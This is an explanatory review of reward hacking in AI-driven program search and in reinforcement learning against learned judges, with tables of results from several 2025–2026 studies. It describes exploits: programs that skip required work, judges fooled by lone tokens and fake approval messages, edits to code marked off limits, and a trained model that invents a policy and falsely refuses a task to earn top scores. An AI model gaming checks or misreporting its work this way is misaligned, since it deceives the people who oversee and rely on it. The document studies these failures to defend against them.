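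Test cases can also leave out part of the intended task. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a program that worked for a grid of any size, but scored it only on perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve's programs became optimal for those sizes but were inconsistent on others. It's hard to call that cheating, since the score didn't reward doing better on the other sizes.

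*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much plainer omission. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its input in a key-value cache, which can take up as much memory as the model. An eviction policy decides which entries to keep. The team evolved policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve, and scored each one by how well a model using it answered questions about long texts. In two of four runs, policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache scored 95.6. The same model scores 95.7 with its whole cache.

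The researchers found the result suspiciously close, checked the policies' output, and saw that the policies had kept every entry. One line of the program was meant to sort the entries by importance and return the last k, but a mutation had deleted the five characters that selected those k. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but did not count the entries kept. The two programs had looked equally good with the exploit, but when the researchers restored the missing characters, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the team's best policy. A policy that keeps everything gets the same answers however badly it ranks the entries, so the exploit also removed the selection pressure to improve the ranking.

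A random deletion could have produced this exploit. Poudel and colleagues now check the number of entries at every stage of evaluation. If a program returns the wrong number, they reject it as invalid rather than giving it a low score.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a similar gap in a benchmark that other researchers had already used. The task is to schedule database transactions so that they finish quickly, and the score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time that the schedule takes. Each program receives three workloads of 100 transactions. The validity check confirms that a schedule contains no repeats, but it does not confirm that every transaction is there. Oved and colleagues ran three search strategies forty times each, and these were the best programs:

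| Search strategy | Best score | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

The ranking on this task therefore rewards leaving work out. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the extreme version, which schedules one transaction per workload. A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding that exploit, and three runs about a 15% chance. OpenEvolve's version is more worrying in practice because its score, 13% above the best legitimate one, looks like an ordinary improvement.

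Some of these omissions are easy to see if someone looks for them, so Bäuerle and colleagues added a critique agent to AlphaEvolve's interface. Before a run starts, the agent checks the experiment's setup for patterns that have led to reward hacking before, which the AlphaEvolve team had collected in a prompt. Users can also try the evaluator in a short test. Eleven mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. They found the critique helpful, but reward hacks remained common during the runs, and one user said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The paper doesn't report rates of hacking with and without the agent, and Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited.

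### Failures that score well, and luck

An evaluator also needs a rule for scoring crashes, timeouts and empty replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by making the system under test fail to reply. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success until the researchers changed the rule.

A program can also benefit from random noise in its score without doing anything unusual. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and, in this case, flag attempts at misuse. One run generated about 2,500 designs. A probe's score depends partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights, and the researchers believe lucky seeds produced a large early improvement in the run.

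If 2,500 equally good designs each receive one noisy score, the highest score will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the true value. Training each design from four seeds and averaging the results would halve both the noise and the overestimate, but would take four times the computation. Kramár and colleagues added repeated seeds to their evaluator. They also tried simulating a simplified search, with assumed distributions for real improvements and for noise, to judge whether the extra computation was worthwhile. They don't report how the search would have gone without the repeats.

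Their other advice is to track measurements that the search is not optimising. They suggest starting with a small run, finding where and why these measurements lag behind the optimised score, and only then starting a larger run. The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues similarly asked for the best score among constructions with no violations, and checked whether gains were larger than chance or rounding error could explain. Neither paper measures how many false improvements these checks caught.

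The cases so far fall into four groups, which differ in whether running the same evaluator again would reveal the problem.

| Fault | Cases | Would a second run reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled judge | The guards and the oracle in Georgiev and colleagues | Only if the trick works some of the time |
| Incomplete check | The falling and pole-like creatures; the empty list; the redefined length; the function tested on a grid; the tilings scored only on perfect squares; the full cache in Poudel and colleagues; the partial schedules in Oved and colleagues | No |
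| Mishandled failure | The missing replies in Kramár and colleagues | Only if the failure was accidental |
| Lucky noise | The early probe designs in Kramár and colleagues | Yes, on average |

The impossible circle packings are harder to classify because Ishibashi and colleagues do not describe the exploits behind them. Their agents worked in a repository that also held the evaluation code, so either an incomplete check or tampering with that code could explain the scores.

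### When a hack becomes a parent

In an evolutionary search, new programs inherit exploits from earlier ones, so an exploit found once can spread. Suppose a population of 1,000 programs contains one hack with the top score, and each round keeps the better half and replaces each survivor with two copies. The number of hacks doubles each round, so after ten rounds every program is a hack. By contrast, each answer in best-of-n selection is a fresh attempt, so finding an exploit once does not make it more common in the next batch.

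Real systems are less extreme, partly because many divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange programs. Selection can still be very concentrated. In the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues adopted from OpenEvolve, an island holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. If that program is a hack, it will be the parent of about 70% of the new ones. The system also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands every 50 programs.

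Inheritance also lets a search build an exploit in stages. The override that won $110 from the guards came after several weaker manipulations, each scoring a little better than the last. A search that started from scratch every time would have had to find equally effective wording in a single attempt.

Poudel and colleagues saw a hack displace a good result in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1,073, the best program was a sound one that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the team's own policy. At iteration 1,264, a program that again kept the whole cache replaced it as the best program, scoring 95.6, and the search did not retain the sound program. The hack came from a separate line of descent. It had changed a function that comments in the file marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce those markers when it applied edits, and its standard prompt did not mention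 them. The researchers propose a change of about ten lines that would reject such edits, but they report no new run with it. They recovered the program from iteration 1,073 and presented it as the run's result.

Vesper tries to keep the search from building on hacks. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags cannot be parents for new programs. Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens, including the tokens used for inspections. The table shows the searches in which agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts.

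| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs produced | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 2.62721 |

Ishibashi and colleagues' figures show a tie between the stronger model's results with and without the second agent, although they write that the agent improved them. When agents could consult the database, the best valid score was lower with the second agent (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). For the weaker model, which produced no detected hacks, the inspections used up budget and the best score fell. Two runs per setting are too few to conclude much from these differences. The best score is also an insensitive measure here, because it doesn't show how much of the budget went on descendants of hacks.

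The second agent is itself a judge. It ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker of the two models, and the paper does not report how many hacks the agent missed or how many sound programs it rejected. For this task, rejecting every score above 2.88 would have caught the absurd results without using a model, though it would not catch a packing with slight overlaps and a plausible score.

### Do the reported gains survive a fresh evaluation?

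In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three search strategies on five tasks, with forty independent runs of 200 iterations for each combination. From the logs, they calculated the best score a researcher could expect from any given number of runs and iterations. On a task that involved planning data transfers, EvoX came last of the three strategies when each had one run and first when each had forty. This shows that comparisons based on a single run are unreliable. Despite its title, the study did not test whether a winning program is as good as its score.

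They re-evaluated winning programs only on transaction scheduling, where each evaluation draws a random workload, and they do not report how much the scores changed. The program that scheduled 3 transactions out of 300 kept its enormous lead because the new workloads went through the same incomplete check. Repeating an evaluation can remove the effect of luck, but finding something the check omits requires a different evaluator or someone who reads the program.

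The work on probes comes closer to a real test. Kramár and colleagues measured AlphaEvolve's final design on data not used in the search, and its weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. When they resampled their results, taking the best of 100 seeds for each design, the evolved design beat the starting one more than 96% of the time. The improvement was still smaller than they had expected from the score during the search. Lucky seeds probably explain part of the shortfall, but the test data also differed in kind from the search data, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

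## How do models trained against learned judges exploit them?

Most of the exploits in evolutionary search relied on something a programmed evaluator failed to test. Learned judges have an additional weakness, because they pick up preferences from their training data that have little to do with quality, and reinforcement learning can shape a model's answers to match. Researchers have found many of these preferences by testing judges, without training a model against them.

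### What judges prefer

The most familiar bias is towards long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the right answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An unbiased reward model would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer was padded. One older model often picked the right answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was not. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

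Reward models also give confident answers higher scores. When Fein and colleagues began the right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. They also found that flattery still raises scores, and that scores depend on the order of the answers and on how closely the writing resembles that of particular language models.

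Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model against one of these reward models, subtracting a penalty for every token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds, but with only one combination of model and reward model.

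*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used an evolutionary search to look for unknown biases in that reward model, which was made by Skywork and led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. One language model proposes a feature, such as a friendly closing line, and another rewrites answers to add or remove it while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps and varies the features that raise the reward model's score but count against an answer when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, judges it. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts.

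One series of candidate biases started with typing errors, moved on to repeated words and extra spaces, and ended with triple spaces between words, which the reward model preferred to normal spacing. On questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised an answer's score by an average of 2.5 points, while Claude preferred the answer with those details in only 16% of pairs. Claude could have its own biases as a judge, but the researchers also checked the candidates by hand and removed any that people would not mind.

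Models can exploit a judge even when it only has to compare their answers with a known correct one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

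The researchers then tried ten such strings on several judges and five sets of questions. On high-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 88% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 24%, GPT-4o 22% and OpenAI's o1 11%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space on 58% of these problems. Newer judges are not reliably better. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected almost every empty answer they tried but accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems.

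### Predicting the first exploit

A list of weaknesses does not show which one a model will learn to exploit. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in a quantity called exposure, which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that are the exploit × judge's false positive rate for that exploit.

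Suppose a model produces 256 answers at each training step, 2% of them use a certain exploit, and the judge accepts that exploit 60% of the time. The exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3. Another exploit might be accepted 90% of the time but appear in only 0.3% of the answers, for an exposure of about 0.7. Someone who tested only the judge would think the second exploit was the bigger problem, although the first is rewarded more often in training.

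To see whether exposure predicts what happens in training, Lyu and colleagues studied 14 exploit patterns, including the lone "{", "Thought process:", bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages telling the judge to approve. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven language models served as judges.

The untrained model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers trained it to produce them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This let them separate how often the model produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

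They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Twenty-four runs paired four judges with hard and easy prompts, nine tested three more judges on hard prompts, and three were controls with no planted exploits. A rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, recorded which accepted answers were wrong. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

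Models exploited their judges in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues then did ten more runs, recording their predictions before training. In four of these runs, a rule blocked one pattern. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one and either the false positive rate or the model's habits predicted it would exploit the other.

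| What was used to predict the first exploit | 12 main runs with exploitation | 4 runs with a pattern blocked | 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 right | 3 right | 6 right |
| False positive rate alone | 6 right | 0 right | 2 right |
| How often the model produced it, alone | 2 right | 2 right | 4 right |

Exposure has a smaller lead over the false positive rate at predicting whether a pattern will be exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the original four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false positive rate 93.7% of the time. A developer who can measure only the judge can therefore still predict fairly well which patterns will be exploited.

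Higher exposure also predicted an earlier start to exploitation, with the starting step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. For the exploit in the earlier example, which had an exposure of about 3, the researchers' fitted rule predicts a start around step 90, with a 90% range from about step 50 to step 165. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

All the exploitation happened on hard prompts, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 were not exploited. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones, which probably explains most of the difference, although the hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources.

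Exposure describes the model before training, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In two of the runs with two patterns, the model began with "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time. By step 300 it had switched to "Thought process:", which was much rarer at first but which the judge accepted 86% of the time. Once nearly every answer in a group contains the first exploit, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can earn a positive advantage. The false positive rate therefore matters more later in training. Blocking a known exploit may also achieve little. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally become dominant, another began spreading rapidly only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

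These results come from one small model, one kind of problem and a list of known exploits. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the model, so they are not 12 independent tests. Planted exploits also made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs (about a quarter), though only 3% to 4% in the runs with two patterns.

The three unseeded controls showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but this doesn't mean the judge was safe. Without seeding, the model produced exploits so rarely that even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded only about 0.03 per step. At that rate, the fitted rule would put the start of exploitation beyond step 10,000, although nobody has tested the rule that far out.

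### Judges that reason before scoring

Other models have found exploits that nobody planted, including much more elaborate ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger model instead of people as the gold standard. That model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9.

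The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some judges learned to give a score directly. Others learned to write out their reasoning first, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three language models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

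As usual, when models were trained against the direct judges, their scores from their own judge rose towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it. When models were trained against the reasoning judges, their gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a rising gold score was the sign that a model was really improving.

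Here the models had also learned to fool the gold judge. In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, answered that platform policy did not allow it to write text, and offered to help with research or study tips instead. It then added a marker suggesting the response had ended and a comment that the response had "correctly refused the task". Finally, it made up a policy that banned essays, advice on habits and texts of 350 words. The gold judge treated this policy as real, reasoned that a refusal was therefore correct, and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

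Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. They had already included rules against such tricks in the gold judge's instructions after seeing similar ones in preliminary experiments. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing section. Among the models the researchers list, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%. The Llama model scored much lower on the hard prompts section, at 39.1%.

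Another version of the Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements the user had never stated and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the competing answer for missing them. Models based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark, so the tricks models learn don't always transfer this well.

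A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned the gold judge's mistakes along with its standards, so a model that exploited a flaw in a reasoning judge also exploited one in the gold judge. The direct judges made different mistakes, so exploiting them did not raise the gold score. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but one of their comparisons supports it. When they trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score did not keep rising.

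| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final view of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.82 | Poor |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.10 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning, with the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Very good, because of deceptive answers |
| 8B, reasoning, with the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Very good, because of deceptive answers |

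The agreement figures measure how closely two judges' scores match, with 100 being a perfect match, on a fixed set of 738 examples. They do not predict the outcome of training. The two 4B judges' figures differ by less than a point, but training against them had opposite effects. The gold judge also gave low scores to models trained against the judge with the highest agreement.

### A hack found by accident

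*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a hack that appeared while a research team was working on something else. The team trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and GPT-4o graded its answers against reference answers. After about 400 steps, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions that GPT-4o also graded, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

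The model had not learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had started adding headings, bullet points, bold text and "Key context" sections to its answers. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, its totals varied by only about one percentage point, so the high marks were not random errors. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% seen during training.

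Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models in a similar style without changing their content. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that formatting alone can raise scores, but GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers, and Su reports no check for that. Reformatting lowered the hacked model's score on HotpotQA by 4 points, as one would expect if its style already suited the judge. But it raised the model's score on SimpleQA by 10 points, and that score fell only when a different model did the reformatting.

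The team replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and never saw the behaviour again, although it trained many more models. Su does not report rerunning the original set-up, so it is unclear whether the new prompt stopped the hack or the hack was just rare. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of producing it, there would be about a 36% chance of not seeing it in 16 more runs.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

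Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Zhao and colleagues measured this accuracy on the VerifyBench benchmark. They also measured how often each judge accepted their ten empty strings, averaged over the five sets of questions.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, a 7B model fine-tuned for grading | 95.0% | 1.1% |
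| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1% | 12.6% |

The judge in the collapsed training run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is more accurate than the 7B model in the same family but accepts about five times as many empty answers. Lyu and colleagues also found that the more accurate of two judges was exploited more often during training. They compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard prompts, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

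Accuracy misses these flaws because it is measured on answers in which exploits are rare. Lyu and colleagues used 1,000 answers written by their model. At the natural rate of 19 exploits in 174,760 answers, a random 1,000 would contain about 0.1 exploits on average. A judge could therefore accept every exploit and lose almost no accuracy on the test, even though training then makes those exploits common.

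Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for how much training can amplify an exploit. If training maximises a judge's score R with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is an exploit, that the judge scores it 10 points above all the others, and that β is 1. The exploit's probability relative to the other answers grows by a factor of about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the trained model's answers. A test on 1,000 answers from the starting model would have only about a 10% chance of including the exploit.

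Adding known exploits to the test set helps against those exploits, but training can find others. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a judge's bias, shifting it onto another feature and overcorrecting it can all produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. To tell these outcomes apart, testers need to optimise a model against the repaired judge and measure several features of its answers besides the one the repair targeted. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported this evidence.

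## When does a pass-or-fail check reduce reward hacking?

For mathematics and code, the usual alternative to a learned judge is a program that checks a much narrower property of the response. If the answer to a problem is 204, for example, the program compares 204 with the number that the model put in a box at the end of its response, and returns a pass or a fail.

### The case for a narrow question

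Since the program checks only the number in the box, padding, flattery and headings cannot raise the reward. The standard for success also stays fixed, whereas a judge's standard depends on the wording of its prompt and how it interprets each answer. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on three open problems and thinks of the evaluation code as "immutable mathematics". He argues that changes to the evolved program affect the search strategy, while changing the evaluation code changes what the experiment means.

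A programmed check is also easier to repair. If it accepts a wrong answer, someone can find the faulty line, correct it and run the old answers through it again. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each problem, lasting from a few hours to two days, partly so that he could close loopholes between runs. Anyone with the problem, the reference answer and the program can also repeat the check and will get the same verdict, without having to trust whoever trained the model.

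DeepSeek chose pass-or-fail checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen hacking with neural reward models, and because retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and their format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the rules evidently gave it enough guidance. But DeepSeek did not publish a matching run in which a reward model graded the same problems, so the result doesn't show how much hacking the rules prevented.

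DeepSeek documents hacking of its reward model for helpfulness, a quality it had no rule for. During training against that model, the reward rose while performance on programming contest problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. It also used a judge, DeepSeek-V3, for some reasoning problems, but to select training examples instead of supplying rewards. The judge compared some answers with reference answers when DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions for the model to imitate. A judge that filters answers once is less exposed to hacking than one that supplies rewards for thousands of steps, because the model has less opportunity to adapt to the judge's mistakes.

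*Tulu 3*, which gave RLVR its name, gave the model 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Programs checked the responses to roughly 30,000 prompts, either for correct answers to mathematics problems or for compliance with explicit instructions. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding a reward model's score to the result of the check gave noisier and generally worse results. But the checks did not prevent over-optimisation. When a weaker KL penalty let the model move further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests. This can happen even if the check makes no mistakes, because it rewards the model for mathematics but not for keeping its other abilities.

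### Rules and judges compared

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules with learned judges, first on a fixed set of answers and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 answers, some of them to general science questions, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

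The researchers then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from the strongest model in the study. At least 98% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules also rejected many right answers. The table shows the share of right answers each checker accepted.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
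| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

In one case, the rules rejected a model's answer of 45° when the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. They also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match. These mistakes affect training as well as test scores. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct and the rules reject one for its format, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47, so training discourages it.

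To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built hybrid checkers, which apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a learned judge. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with the rules alone and with several hybrids. To look for hacking, they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Judge added to the rules | Rejected right answers it recovered | Problems where it accepted an empty symbol | Exploited in training? | AIME 2024 score |
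|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | No | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general model | 49% | 23.6% | No | 20.4% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model fine-tuned for grading | 62% | 29.5% | Yes | 17.8% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning first | 78% | 0.2% | No | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning had made R1-Distill-Verifier better at grading ordinary answers. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave the model being trained rose sharply, and GPT-4o's assessment of that model later fell steeply. The model had started to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The hybrid design doesn't protect against this, because the rules nearly always reject these wrong answers and pass them to the judge.

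The average score over six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3 with the general model as the judge, 55.0 with rules alone, and 55.6 with the exploited judge at its best checkpoint. The difference was larger when the researchers trained on general science questions. The untrained model scored 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Training raised this to 41.4% with rules alone and to 45.0% with a hybrid that used a different fine-tuned judge, but lowered it to 35.9% with R1-Distill-Verifier. The judge in the hybrid was also flawed, and accepted gibberish on 18.1% of problems in a separate test. So a flawed judge can be worth adding where rules reject about half of the right answers, provided that the model does not learn to exploit its flaws.

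The general model in the table also accepted many empty symbols, but the model trained against it did not exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their trained model was too weak to find the flaw. Lyu and colleagues, who trained models against the same judge, offer a more precise explanation. Exploitation occurred in one of their three runs on hard prompts, and only in that run did an exploit's exposure start above 1.92. The table's "No" for this judge therefore comes from one model and one run, and a model with different habits might well exploit the judge. The evidence for xVerify is stronger. A smaller version of it accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it in training.

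Huang and colleagues think that xVerify resists manipulation because it gives a verdict without intermediate reasoning that an answer could influence. Omitting the reasoning can't be enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues found that models exploited judges that scored answers to open-ended requests without reasoning first. xVerify's task is also much easier, because it only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference.

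Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they accept nearly all right answers, and elsewhere adding a judge that gives its verdict directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a more recent training recipe, uses a learned judge to compare answers with references. It tested 13 such judges and one rule-based checker on 168 examples, and compared models trained with each kind of scorer. A strong judge mattered most when answers were hard to verify. The choice of scorer mattered less on DeepScaleR, probably because many of its answers are plain numbers. The recipe shows that a "verifiable" reward may still come from a learned model, though one recipe doesn't show what the leading laboratories do in 2026.

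### What a check needs

A check helps only if wrong outputs that pass are rare among the outputs the search can produce. Comparing whole numbers usually meets this condition. For example, AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a random guess passes about once in 1,000 attempts. R1-Distill-Verifier did not meet the condition, because it accepted an empty symbol on almost three in ten problems. Yes-or-no questions are also a poor choice, even with a perfect checker, because half of all blind guesses pass.

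The check also has to cover the whole aim. Bérczi gives the example of packing equal circles into a unit square so that they are as large as possible. The evolved program proposes only the centres, and the evaluation code works out the largest radius that fits:

r = min(smallest distance from a centre to a side, half the smallest distance between two centres).

With this radius the circles cannot overlap or stick out of the square, so the calculation covers every requirement of the problem. By contrast, the answer check for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not cover readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to follow. This is a failure only if someone needs to read the reasoning.

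The search must not be able to alter the check. In Bérczi's experiments, AlphaEvolve could rewrite only a marked block of code, typically a single function, and the evaluation code was in a separate, fixed module. The OpenEvolve runs of Poudel and colleagues only partly met this condition, because nothing enforced the markers for off-limits code.

Even a complete and well-protected check is useless if it misstates the task. One of Bérczi's problems concerns whether a graph can be reconstructed from the pieces left after deleting each of its vertices in turn. The names of the vertices are irrelevant, but a program tested on only one labelling of each graph could learn to rely on them. His evaluation code therefore relabels each graph at random several times and generally counts the worst result, or something close to it. A reference answer can also become wrong when it is converted into a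 form that software can compare. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that this conversion may change the mathematical expression, and the checker then compares every answer with the wrong target. The Skywork team examined several rule-based checkers by hand on a small sample of problems and dropped two of them. The one they relied on could still make mistakes with unusual formatting or with problems that have several answers.

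A check also needs a sensible rule for outputs that it cannot assess normally. *Tulu 3* gave a 10-point penalty to any response that reached the length limit before it was finished, so a model could not gain by rambling until it was cut off. One AlphaEvolve experiment wrongly counted missing replies as successes. Treating crashes and timeouts as failures is the safer default, but a slow checker will then reject some correct outputs. Counting these cases separately from wrong answers is useful because a sudden increase may point to a fault in the checker or a new exploit.

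### Binary, programmed or external?

Pass-or-fail checks tend to be binary, programmed and external, so it is hard to tell which property reduces hacking. The experiments with learned judges help separate these properties. All the judges that Huang et al. and Lyu et al. used in training gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the models could not alter them. The models still exploited several of these judges, so being binary and external is not enough.

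A binary reward stops exploits from outscoring correct answers, and an external check prevents tampering. But neither reduces the number of wrong answers the check would accept.

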